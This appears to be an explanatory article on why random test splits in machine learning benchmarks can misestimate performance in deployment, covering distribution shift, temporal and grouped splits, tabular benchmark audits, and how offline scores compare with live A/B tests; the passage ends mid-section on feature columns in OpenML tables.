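# Random Test Splits and Real Deployment: How Machine Learning Benchmarks Differ from Practice

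## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what a random split measures

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test for comparing predictive models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic recipe as splitting a dataset in two, letting competing model builders do anything with the training part, and ranking their models by how well they predict the test part. Organisers publish the dataset and usually pick the test records at random. But a bank using a model may need predictions about next month's payments, and a hospital may need them for patients at a clinic that contributed no data. Those cases may differ from the collected ones in ways that a random sample of the collected ones cannot reveal.

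The case for random test records assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each record is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper on testing generative AI, notes that practitioners often treat this requirement as a minor detail, although the whole method depends on it. The problem is easiest to see in tabular data, where each row is a record (a payment, a patient, a house) and each column is a feature of it.

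### Expected error and the test average

In supervised learning, a record pairs the inputs x with the outcome y that a model should predict. A learning algorithm fits a model f to the training data. A model that memorised those records would score perfectly on them and fail on all others, which is an extreme case of what *Cross-validation*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes as overfitting. Practitioners therefore hold back other records as validation and test data. They use validation data to choose among models and to set hyperparameters, which are settings that fitting does not change, such as the depth of a decision tree. They use test data for the final measurement, and these data should play no part in fitting or choosing.

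A loss function puts a number on each mistake. For a classifier it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for a numerical prediction it is often the squared difference between f(x) and y. If P is the distribution that produces the records, the expected error of f, also called its risk, is its average loss over everything P could produce:

R_P(f) = E loss(f(x), y), where (x, y) comes from P.

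Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows P. With m test records, the analyst computes the test average instead:

(1/m) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i).

Once training is over, f is fixed. If the test records are drawn from P independently of everything that went into f, each term of the sum has expectation R_P(f) by definition. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the test average has expectation (1/m) · m · R_P(f) = R_P(f). The test average is therefore an unbiased estimate of R_P(f) for any model, whether a straight line or a neural network. This argument does not apply to the training data, because the algorithm picked f to make the losses on those records small, so f depends on them. The same problem affects validation scores, to a lesser degree, once the analyst has used them to choose a model.

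An unbiased estimate can still differ from the true error rate. If the test records are also independent of one another, the typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is inversely proportional to the square root of m, the number of test records. For a classifier whose true error rate is 10%, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 test records and 0.3 with 10,000.

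### Two separate failures

In the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer define risk under the distribution of the data the model will be used on. If the model is used on records from a distribution Q that differs from the test distribution P, the test average is still a good estimate of R_P(f), but the practitioner needs R_Q(f).

A hypothetical fraud model errs on 5% of card payments in shops and 40% of payments through a new app. If app payments make up 2% of the data, the expected error is 5.7%. If their share rises to 30%, the expected error is 15.5%, even though the model has not changed and 5.7% was correct for the original mix. More test records from the original distribution P would only have made the 5.7% estimate more precise. There is no general limit on how large the gap between test error and deployment error can be. *Environment and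 Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme example of a cat-and-dog classifier for which the distribution of pictures stays the same but every label flips. Without labels from the new period, nobody could detect the change.

Dependence between training and test records does its damage even when P never changes. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, use a standard statistical model of repeated measurements:

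y = xᵀβ + δ_j + ε.

Here xᵀβ is the part of the outcome that the inputs explain, δ_j is an effect shared by all records of customer j, and ε is noise specific to one record. Suppose for simplicity that the inputs explain nothing, that δ has variance 4 across customers and ε has variance 1, and that each customer has many records. A random split then puts records from every customer in both the training and test sets. A model that can identify customers learns each δ_j from the training records, so its squared error on the test records is close to 1. For a new customer, the best guess is the overall average, and the expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. Taken one at a time, the records of old and new customers follow the same distribution and differ only in their relation to the training data. The proof above fails at the step that treats the test records as fresh draws, because f already contains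 information about these customers.

Ordinary random testing can suit correlated data. If the company will only make predictions about its existing customers, 1 is the right answer and 5 is too pessimistic. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, gave a criterion for when standard testing suits correlated data, mainly for linear models with squared error. Yuval and Rosset show that the criterion holds for any loss function. Standard testing is suitable if a held-out record and the training set have the same joint distribution as a future record and the training set. When that condition fails, the bias for a broad class of losses depends on how much more closely predictions track outcomes in the test than they will in use.

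Dependence among the test records alone is a less serious problem. If 30 people supply 600 segments of brain recordings, and none of them appears in training, the test average is still an unbiased estimate for new people. But Baygin and colleagues count 30 independent units rather than 600, so the uncertainty is wider.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability, a weaker condition than i.i.d., is enough for a random split. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables Z_1, …, Z_n as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Informally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Exchangeable records all have the same distribution, but they may depend on one another. In a shuffled pack of cards, for example, every position is equally likely to hold the ace of spades, but once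 the ace has been dealt, it cannot appear again. The book also gives a smaller example with two records, each either 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two records leaves these probabilities unchanged, but if one record is 0, the other is three times as likely to be 1 as 0.

Exchangeability is closer to the i.i.d. assumption when the sequence is infinite. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. It behaves as if one distribution were chosen at random and every record were then drawn independently from it.

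Exchangeability is enough to make a model's expected loss on a held-out record equal its expected loss on a future record, even without independence. If the collected records and the future record are exchangeable together, swapping the held-out record with the future one leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A model fitted only to other collected records therefore has the same expected loss on both. The equality also holds when the loss is averaged over m held-out records.

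Shuffling a table makes its rows exchangeable with one another whatever their history, and Yuval and Rosset rely on this in their proof. A random split therefore always gives a sound estimate of how well a model fitted to part of the table predicts other rows of the same table. Shuffling cannot ensure that next month's row will behave like those rows, because that depends on what happens in the world.

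### Random, temporal and grouped splits

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that under the i.i.d. assumption the data can be split in any way, including by putting the first rows in one set and the last rows in the other. It still recommends shuffling unless the order carries information worth keeping, because real files may be sorted alphabetically or in some other meaningful order. For product reviews sorted by date, it suggests training on the earlier reviews and validating on the later ones.

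A random split divides the records by chance, ignoring time and origin, often with 80% for training. For recommender systems, which suggest films or products, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes random splits that shuffle all interactions together from those that shuffle within each user's history and those that hold out one random interaction per user. In a temporal split, every test record is later than every training record. A grouped split keeps all records from one person, site or other source on the same side, so the model is tested on sources that are new to it.

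*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets that uses all of these splits. It divides grouped tasks into those with one outcome per group, such as whether a customer is a fraudster, given all their transactions, and those with one outcome per record, such as what will happen to each patient of a hospital outside the training data. Some tables would allow either a temporal or a grouped split, but splitting by one does not remove the other structure from the data. The same customers can appear before and after a cut-off date, and records from different hospitals can come from the same winter.

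A single split wastes data. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* that a small training set makes the model look worse than one fitted to all the data, while a small test set makes the error estimate noisy. A common compromise is to train on two thirds of the data. Cross-validation eases this trade-off by cutting the data into k parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn after training on the others. The average over folds is steadier than the result of one split. Because each fold produces its own model, the average estimates how well the learning method does on average over training sets rather than the error of the one model that is deployed, though the two are usually close. The folds' training sets overlap, so their scores are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval computed from them is unreliable.

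Choosing hyperparameters requires a second split. The outer split sets aside the final test data, and the inner split divides the remaining data for tuning and choosing models. When both splits use cross-validation, the procedure is called nested cross-validation, and it requires many model fits. With 3 outer folds, 8 inner folds and 25 candidate settings, the formula from Baygin and colleagues gives 3 × (8 × 25 + 1) = 603 fits.

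### One table of transactions, two practitioners

*Beyond IID* illustrates the choice of split with two people who have the same table of card transactions. Alice investigates past fraud, and her model flags archived transactions for a team to follow up. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so his model must judge transactions that have not happened yet.

Alice can split at random, even though her transactions are not independent. The transactions she needs to classify come from the same historical pool as the ones she trains on, and within that pool they are exchangeable. A temporal split would underestimate her model's performance, because it would leave out training examples from the test period, which she actually has. Bob needs a temporal split. With a random split, his model would train on transactions from the days before and after each test transaction and could learn fraud patterns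 that nobody would have known about at the time, so his score would be too high.

The appropriate split therefore depends on the intended use and cannot be determined from the table alone. Hornung and colleagues say that, in general, test data should reflect the new observations to which the model will be applied. Baygin and colleagues put this into practice by having the analyst decide what will be new in use (a record, a patient, a device, a centre) before choosing the number of folds. Repeating the wrong kind of split does not correct it. A hundred random splits of Bob's table would give him a very stable answer, but to Alice's question rather than his own.

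However, Alice can use a random split to estimate performance on the transactions without known outcomes only if those with known outcomes are typical of them. If investigators checked only payments that already looked suspicious, the labelled and unlabelled parts of the archive are different populations, and a random split of the labelled part measures performance only on that part.

### What can change between training and use

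Researchers sort the differences between P and Q by which part of the joint distribution changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that predict students' answers, starts from the identity

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. In label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes while P(x | y) stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, or concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input can have a different correct label. For example, job titles acquire new meanings over the years, and the usual word for a soft drink varies across the United States.

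These categories overlap in real data. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of everyone else does. When 2% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has a 14% chance of having it. When 20% of patients have influenza, that chance is 67%. A change in the outcome rate alone therefore changes the correct prediction from the same symptom. Changes over time often combine all the types. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) gives the example of house prices, which can depend on housing policy and swings in public mood as well as the recorded features of a house.

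These shifts call for different remedies. With covariate shift, an analyst can give more weight to training records that resemble the new inputs, provided the training data contain some. With label shift, the analyst can often estimate the new outcome rates from a decent model's predictions on unlabelled data. After a thorough change of concept, the analyst can do little except collect new labels.

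### Metrics and model families

Tabular benchmarks mostly use a few measures. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-loss penalises a classifier for giving low probability to the outcome that occurred, most heavily when it was confidently wrong. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of a numerical error, in the units of the outcome. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark, combines results from many datasets using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of comparisons. TabArena gives a rating of 1,000 to a random forest with default settings, while BeyondArena gives it to a default XGBoost, so ratings from the two are not interchangeable. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two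 rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If two rankings of four models disagree about one of the six pairs, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Linear and logistic regression are simple baselines. Random forests average many decision trees, while gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are plain neural networks; RealMLP is a recent version, and TabM combines several such networks in one. Retrieval-based models such as TabR and ModernNCA predict from the training records most similar to the new record. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT are pretrained on many tables and use a new table's training rows as context to make predictions, without further fitting.

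### Why chance became the default

Random splits are common largely because they are convenient. In scikit-learn, a random split takes one function call and works on any table, even one without dates or customer numbers. Analysts can repeat it as often as they like to average out luck. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* adds that random splitting makes methods easier to compare when everyone uses the same protocol. For a temporal split, analysts have to choose a cut-off date and how far ahead to predict, and two careful teams may choose differently.

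In many cases the default is also correct. It suits Alice's archive and any other job in which people label a random sample of a fixed collection and a model labels the rest. It is reasonable for laboratory measurements too, where there is no reason to expect the relation between inputs and outcome to drift. TabArena includes datasets of this kind, on the strength of concrete mixes and the noise of aerofoils.

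Erickson and colleagues state that TabArena's first version covers only i.i.d. data and leaves temporal dependence, groups of related records and distribution shift to future work. They included a dataset only if a random split suited its original task. Of the datasets that passed every other test, all of which earlier benchmarks had used, 51 met this condition and 68 did not. The exact count depends on human judgement, because the files rarely contained what a dataset's creators had wanted to predict, and two of the researchers read up on each dataset to find out.

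## How practitioners test models before and after deployment

Work on a benchmark like TabArena ends with a score on held-out records, but a company that uses a model every day treats such a score as an early check and keeps measuring the model's performance for as long as it runs. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers about this work. Each was responsible for a model in production (live use). Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at medium-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more. Their products ranged from chatbots to autonomous vehicles. The interviews took place in the 2021–2022 academic year, so they describe practice before generative AI spread widely.

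The study separates single-use from repeated-use machine learning. In single-use work, an analyst produces predictions once to inform a decision, usually in a report. In repeated-use work, a product such as a voice assistant or a recommender system continually needs new predictions. Alice's search through archived card payments resembles single-use work, and Bob's attempt to stop fraud as it happens is a clear case of repeated use. Shankar and colleagues studied only repeated use.

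Interviews show what people say they do and why, but not how common a practice is or whether it works. In a similar study, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) identified 18 recurring problems from their interviews and then asked practitioners how often they met each one, but only 21 people answered.

### From raw data to an offline score

Suppose a team wants to replace its fraud model. A pipeline collects and cleans new payments on a schedule, often daily. At this stage, the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed check that values stay within set bounds, that the expected columns are present and that not too many entries are missing. A failed check can stop the later steps, because a model retrained on corrupted records will make bad predictions until somebody notices.

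Labels are harder to check because people who label the same record often disagree, and for many products the true outcome arrives late. An engineer at a small finance company said that feedback always took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. An offline test for such a product should leave a time gap between the training and validation records that matches the delay. Some teams pay for faster labels, and one hired freelancers to label about 20 records by hand every day.

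Engineers then run experiments, which they judge by measures such as accuracy or squared error on held-out data. Half of the interviewees recommended looking for gains in the data, typically in new features, before trying a new kind of model. Benchmarks usually keep the features fixed and compare models. One engineer's company still used models that were six or seven years old.

Ten of the 18 engineers said they regularly update their evaluation data with failures from live use. At one company, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people review once a week. Analysts then collect similar records and add them to the validation set. Another team groups its model's errors and builds a separate validation set for each group on which the model does badly. These updates keep the test close to current data and protect small groups of users by exposing errors that an overall average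 would hide.

But when the test set changes, Bob cannot compare a score from March with one from June unless he runs both models on the same records. A set enriched with past failures is also no longer a random sample, so the average error on it does not estimate the expected error in use. The set works more like a list of known faults that a new model must not repeat. The first version of *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports that a candidate model typically has to beat the score that the current production model achieved in its own evaluation.

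### Release in stages

A model that passes offline tests goes to a small group of users, then to larger ones. The companies in the study used between one and four stages before full release, with names such as test, shadow, canary and A/B. At many of them, the first live stage covers 1% of traffic. Some add a sandbox stage before that, where staff pretend to be customers and try to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Engineers review the results at each stage and decide by hand whether the model moves on.

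The most informative stage is usually an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old model or the new one and compares the two groups on a product metric, such as the share of visitors who subscribe or the number who cancel. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, so the team does not have to assume that old data resemble current data. The result still applies only to those weeks. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that a model went to all users only after a statistically significant rise in subscriptions.

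*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) is an unusually open account of how Microsoft tested a single model to replace three that suggested code edits. Microsoft A/B tested 24 candidates and stopped four early, mostly because interim results were clearly worse. In the first phase, most of the other rejected candidates were rejected for faults such as malformed edits and duplicated code. In the second, most were rejected because users accepted fewer suggestions or kept less of the suggested code.

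The last candidate's results depended on the software around the model, which an offline score for the model would not reflect. When the team swapped in the new model alone, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The team then tested the same model with four changes to how the editor handles and displays its output. This time, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions than with the old system, although the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the 12 metrics tested. The loss of retained code was not significant in this test.

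### Monitoring and retraining

After release, Bob's team would watch the incoming payments, the model's predictions and, once labels arrive, its errors. Some interviewees used a fixed minimum, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. When a model fails, the quickest response is often to switch to an older or simpler model that the team keeps ready, or to add a hand-written rule. Automatic alerts are less helpful because many are false. One engineer estimated that 90% need no immediate action.

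Most teams also retrain on a schedule. In the study, the intervals ranged from an hour to a few months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing them. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind", and another team started the next run when the last one finished, after three or four hours. A third retrained daily so that a stale model could do harm for no longer than a day. Training lag is the time between the newest training record and the period to be predicted. A test that fits a model once and scores it on a whole year of later data measures performance at a much longer lag than a team that retrains daily would allow.

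Surveys suggest that many organisations do not monitor their deployed models thoroughly. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Of these, 70% had encountered problems in deployed systems, including falling accuracy, and many monitored by hand because they found automatic tools too complex or unsuited to their product. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. Neither result gives a reliable rate for the industry. Naveed and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid panel, and 35% of their respondents lived in Pakistan.

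### A factory test in which a random split hid drift

Machines that inspect soldered circuit boards raise many false alarms, and a worker has to check each rejected board by hand. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested models that would sort these alarms and let some boards skip the manual check. They decided in advance that a model had to remove at least 40% of the false alarms while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. Accuracy was not a useful measure because about 99% of the alarms were false, so a rule that called every alarm false was 99.2% accurate even though it missed every defect.

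Pfab and Rothering sorted the records by time and split them in half. They treated the earlier half as many researchers would, using a random 80% for training and tuning and the other 20% for testing. They divided the later half into five consecutive slices, each the size of the random test set, to imitate five periods of use. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

Two random forest variants met the targets on average on the random test set. In the first slice of later data, one missed 7.3% of the defects and the other 10.2%. The average miss rates across all five slices ranged from 5.3% to 15%, so neither model came near the 1% limit in any period. Both still removed roughly 40% to 80% of the false alarms, so managers who tracked only the labour saved would have considered the project a success.

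A weakness of the experiment is that results on the random test set varied a lot between the ten runs, and some runs missed the targets, so a cautious team might have rejected both models without seeing any later data. But this variation alone does not easily explain why the average defect rate was at least five times the limit in every slice. A plot of the data also showed clusters of records that appeared only in certain periods, and a random split had spread these clusters across training and test data.

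The failure would have been hard to notice after deployment, because the true labels come from the workers' checks, and a board they don't check gets no label. Pfab and Rothering suggest that a factory could keep inspecting a random sample of the boards its model passes.

### Why a better offline score may not improve the product

Bob has the same problem with missing labels. If his model blocks a payment, he may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so his next training set will contain confirmed outcomes mainly for payments that the old model let through. An offline test on this data favours models that do well on those payments. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023) lists such feedback loops among the peculiarities of machine learning software, including hidden ones in which two systems influence each other indirectly.

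Accuracy can also drop after release because features are computed differently in training and in live use. A team may calculate a customer's average spending from a cleaned archive for training, but use a separate, faster program when a payment comes in. If the two calculations treat missing values differently, the live model receives inputs unlike any it was tested on. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues about a corrupted fill-in value for missing features and a feature that had lacked half its entries for a long time. Such problems usually showed up as a large drop from offline to live accuracy right after release, which a team can see only if labels arrive quickly.

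Even a correct and current offline score may measure the wrong thing. Booking.com, the travel website, wants people to complete bookings, but clicks are more frequent and easier to predict. One of its models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked, presumably to compare them, and then booked less often because they had too many similar options. Slower pages can also reduce bookings. When the company slowed its pages artificially, a 30% increase in delay lowered its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5% in relative terms, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). A larger model can therefore predict better but still lose bookings if it slows the page.

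### How closely offline and live gains agree

Both examples come from a 2019 paper in which Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez described about 150 models in use at Booking.com. They also compared offline and live gains in 23 cases, each testing a new model against one that had already proved its value in a randomised trial. According to *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper, the correlation between the offline improvement and the change in the business metric was −0.1, so the size of an offline gain did not help to predict the live gain.

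With only 23 comparisons, the usual 90% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relation but not a weak one. The comparisons also came from mature products, where the easy improvements had already been made and the old and new models mostly agreed. Motohashi's (2019) slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, give an example. If the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its errors but adds new errors in 5% of cases, the two differ in only about 15% of cases, and the other 85% provide no information about which model is better.

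The Copilot report offers a newer comparison with a similar result. Microsoft's teams checked whether scores on five offline benchmarks correlated with live metrics across their 20 completed A/B tests. After correction for the number of pairs tested, none of the associations shown in the report was significant. The samples were again small, because the teams analysed each phase separately and no phase had more than ten experiments. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to pass the usual significance threshold, even before correction. Selection probably weakens the relation further, since candidates with poor offline scores seldom reach a live test.

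At Amazon, by contrast, the best offline metrics usually predicted which model would win a live test. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results. For the live test, the researchers merged each pair's rankings into one list, showed it to customers and counted the units bought from each ranking. The live difference was statistically significant in 101 pairs, and the best offline metrics predicted the winner in 97% of those. Other offline metrics, based on each product's estimated probability of purchase, predicted the winner in only 66% to 78%.

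These findings are compatible because Amazon's figure is about which model wins, while Booking.com's correlation is about the size of the difference. Amazon's best offline metrics also counted actual purchases, as the live metric did, on about two million queries that the team replayed shortly after customers had typed them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar result for a chatbot model. Over ten versions, an offline score trained to predict whether users would react with "love" had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of that reaction, though some other signals did less well. The evidence suggests that offline scores are most useful when they use recent data and predict the same behaviour that the live test counts.

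Companies can test which offline metrics predict online results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used one model at the online shop OTTO to serve several groups of users at once, with a different offline performance profile for each group. They could then see which offline metrics changed with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold.

### What live tests cannot replace

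Live tests are slow. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) reports that, for one advertising model at the Korean company NAVER, the offline estimate was ready on 18 July 2025, three days after development ended, but the live test finished only on 9 August. Engineers in the 2022 version of the interview study said that a full staged release could take several months. Each live comparison also needs the attention of many customers to reach a clear result, and a poor model can drive some of them away. For a medical or safety-critical model, the risk of poor performance may rule out a live trial until much other testing is complete.

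Offline experiments keep getting easier to run. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that design and run experiments on industrial recommender systems. Of 636 completed experiments that changed a model, 560 beat the existing business model's AUC offline. Many of them built on earlier versions that already beat it, so this is not a success rate. No company could run a full A/B test on hundreds of candidates, so teams have to use offline scores to choose which ones to test live. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), the team likewise chose its settings by replaying past data, then used live experiments to make the final decision.

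Live results are also private and hard to compare. Booking.com's 23 comparisons concern its own customers, its own metrics and the models it was running. Nobody outside the company can repeat them, and a gain over its old model doesn't show whether gradient-boosted trees or a neural network would suit a hospital better. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company had more than 480 models in 2024, making 400 billion predictions a day, but outsiders can learn very little from them about which methods work best in general. To learn that, researchers need public data and a common test. Pfab and Rothering used a public dataset and released their code, so anyone can check their result or try a better model on the same five slices. None of the four earlier studies of false alarms that they reviewed in detail had published its data or code.

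## What benchmark datasets leave out

Pfab and Rothering could test their factory models on later boards because they could sort the public records by time. Many popular benchmark tables do not allow this. After an organisation collects the data, several people may copy, clean and rename the table before it becomes a benchmark, and each of them can remove information that a realistic split requires.

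### From a customer database to a benchmark

The telecom company Orange supplied customer records for the 2009 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. One task was to predict which customers would buy an upgrade or an extra service (upselling). A company would use such a model on future decisions, but the public table has no dates and its columns are anonymous. A user cannot tell which customers came first, or whether a column describes something that happened before or after the purchase. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) found a benchmark version with 5,032 rows and 45 columns. The table for another task from the same contest, which *Beyond IID* lists among BeyondArena's datasets, has 50,000 rows and 212 columns. The smaller version apparently omits most of the original data, and it permits only a random split.

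Repositories can also obscure where a table came from. BeyondArena's curators found many copies under new names and without credit to the original on OpenML and Kaggle, large collections to which anyone can upload data. They suspect that Kaggle's upvotes and medals encourage users to make a copy look like a new contribution. A benchmark that includes both a table and its copy counts the same data twice. For example, the benchmark tables that Rubachev and colleagues examined included California housing, a table of house prices from the 1990 US census, and a near-copy called houses, in which two features differed slightly.

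Even when a dataset's source is known, a benchmark may omit the source's warnings. One tabular dataset describes hand gestures from seven videos of three people. The paper that introduced it mentioned that testing on a person who also appears in the training data affects the score, but later deep learning papers split the rows at random.

A benchmark can also leave out the task its data were collected for. Researchers recorded the airway pressure of bleeding pigs to see whether it could reveal a haemorrhage before it became critical. The recordings are now in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series (sequences of measurements), where the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 datasets in the archive to their sources and judged that 52 of the tasks did not correspond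 to any real prediction problem. One such task is to tell whether an Italian electricity demand curve comes from the colder or the warmer half of the year, which anyone with the date would already know.

In at least 41 of the 128 datasets, the test data were not independent of the training data, either because identical series appeared in both or because the split handled people or recording sessions wrongly. The exact number is unknown because 65 datasets lacked the information about people or sessions needed for a full check. An artificial task can still show that one algorithm recognises patterns better than another, and Swelam and colleagues accept the archive for that purpose. But a high score at identifying pigs is not evidence that the same method can reliably alert a vet to bleeding.

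### An audit of 100 tables

Rubachev and colleagues checked 100 classification and regression tables from earlier tabular benchmarks for similar faults. Eleven had leakage, meaning that training or model choice used information that would be unavailable for a real prediction. Thirteen were synthetic with little documentation or had no traceable source. Twenty-five held data that is not naturally tabular, such as images flattened into rows of numbers, for which other kinds of model usually work much better. These groups overlap, and a table of computer-generated letter shapes belongs to all three.

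Among the tables without such faults, 53 could contain drift because their creators had collected the data over time. Only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a temporal split. In TabZilla, a benchmark of 36 tables, 12 needed a temporal split and none allowed one. In a well-known 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, a temporal split was appropriate for 22 tables and possible for five.

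The figure of 53 reflects a judgement about how people would use the tables, and nobody can measure drift in a table without dates. One of the 53 is a snapshot of rental listings from a Brazilian website. Someone filling in missing values within that snapshot could split it at random, as Alice does with her archive of card payments. A company pricing next year's listings would need later data, which the table does not contain.

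The leaks had various causes. The table called sulfur originally had two outcomes to predict, the concentrations of hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide gas. The benchmark version used one of them as an input for predicting the other. That column was far more informative than any of the proper inputs, which are readings from physical sensors.

The visualizing_soil table contains measurements of the electrical resistivity of soil at points on a grid, and resistivity was the intended outcome to predict. Later versions on OpenML instead used the first column, which was only a technical variable. On this accidental task, a rule that switches between two simple formulas does as well as the best algorithm in an earlier comparison and better than four others.

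The Facebook comments table had sensible inputs and a sensible outcome, the number of comments that will appear within a given period. But it contains the same comments at different times, so a random split puts closely related rows in both the training and test data. TabR, which predicts from similar training records, made extreme gains because of this overlap. Deleting one column fixes the sulfur table, but the Facebook table needs a different split. Researchers still use such tables partly because machine learning has no common procedure for withdrawing a faulty dataset.

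### Fewer features than a company would use

The audit also found that benchmark tables tend to have fewer and more general features than tables used in practice. Most of the 100 tables had fewer than 60 features and fewer than 100,000 rows, and the median number of features in the earlier benchmarks ranged from 10 to 23. Public data often contain only general facts. A table for predicting flight delays, for example, has little beyond the airline, the flight, the time and the two airports, and lacks most of the information that would explain a delay.

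Rubachev and colleagues built TabReD, a collection of eight tables, to fill both gaps. All eight have dates and a temporal split, with a median of 261 features. Four come from Kaggle competitions and concern Moscow house prices, home insurance quotes, discount offers and loan defaults. The other four come from live systems at a large technology company, and the tasks are to predict cooking times for restaurant orders, arrival times for grocery deliveries, car journey times and the temperature. The Moscow table has 387 features, compared with eight in California housing. Its features describe the property, its neighbourhood and the state of the economy at the time of sale.

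Much of this difference comes from feature engineering, which means calculating useful inputs from raw records. A delivery company might calculate a courier's average speed over the last hour, day and week. These averages are strongly correlated, and some may add nothing to the prediction. For the Kaggle tables, Rubachev and colleagues adapted feature engineering from competition forums and top solutions. For the company's tables, they used the exact features from its live systems.

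Extra features can change which model wins, because some models are less affected by useless features than others. Suppose a method measures how similar two records are by adding up the squared differences between their features, and the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For two random records, each feature adds 2 to the sum on average, with a variance of 8. Two useful features therefore add 4 on average. If there are also 200 useless features, their total has a standard deviation of √(200 × 8) = 40, so chance largely determines which record appears most similar. Correlated features also distort the sum, because the method counts ten versions of the same average ten times.

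Retrieval-based models such as TabR and ModernNCA learn how to compare records, which can reduce the problems caused by noisy and correlated features but may not remove them. A decision tree considers features one at a time and can leave useless ones out. Rubachev and colleagues suggested that noisy and correlated features, as well as temporal drift, might help explain why retrieval-based models did worse on TabReD than on older benchmarks. TabReD combines many features with temporal splits, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

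In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025), Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues tested the effect of features more directly, using guillermo, a table with more than 4,000 features. They kept only the 200 with the highest importance scores in a default LightGBM model. All the models improved, and TabM, a neural network, moved slightly ahead of the tree-based models, which had been clearly better on the full table.

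That is a single table, and width may matter less in general. In BeyondArena, tabular foundation models appeared weaker on tables with more than 100 columns, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for other properties, such as the number of rows. Of these wide tables, 35% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 4% of the others. But the analysis covered only the best foundation model on each table, so it does not show how useless features affect retrieval-based models or MLPs.

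### Forbidden features and altered versions

Tschalzev and colleagues also examined the 2022 benchmark by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, a set of 45 tables from OpenML. Grinsztajn and colleagues selected the tables largely by measurable properties such as size. Many OpenML tables contain columns that a model should not use, because they identify a record or hold values that would not be known at the time of prediction. Uploaders can mark these columns to be ignored, but for many tables the marks are missing or incomplete.

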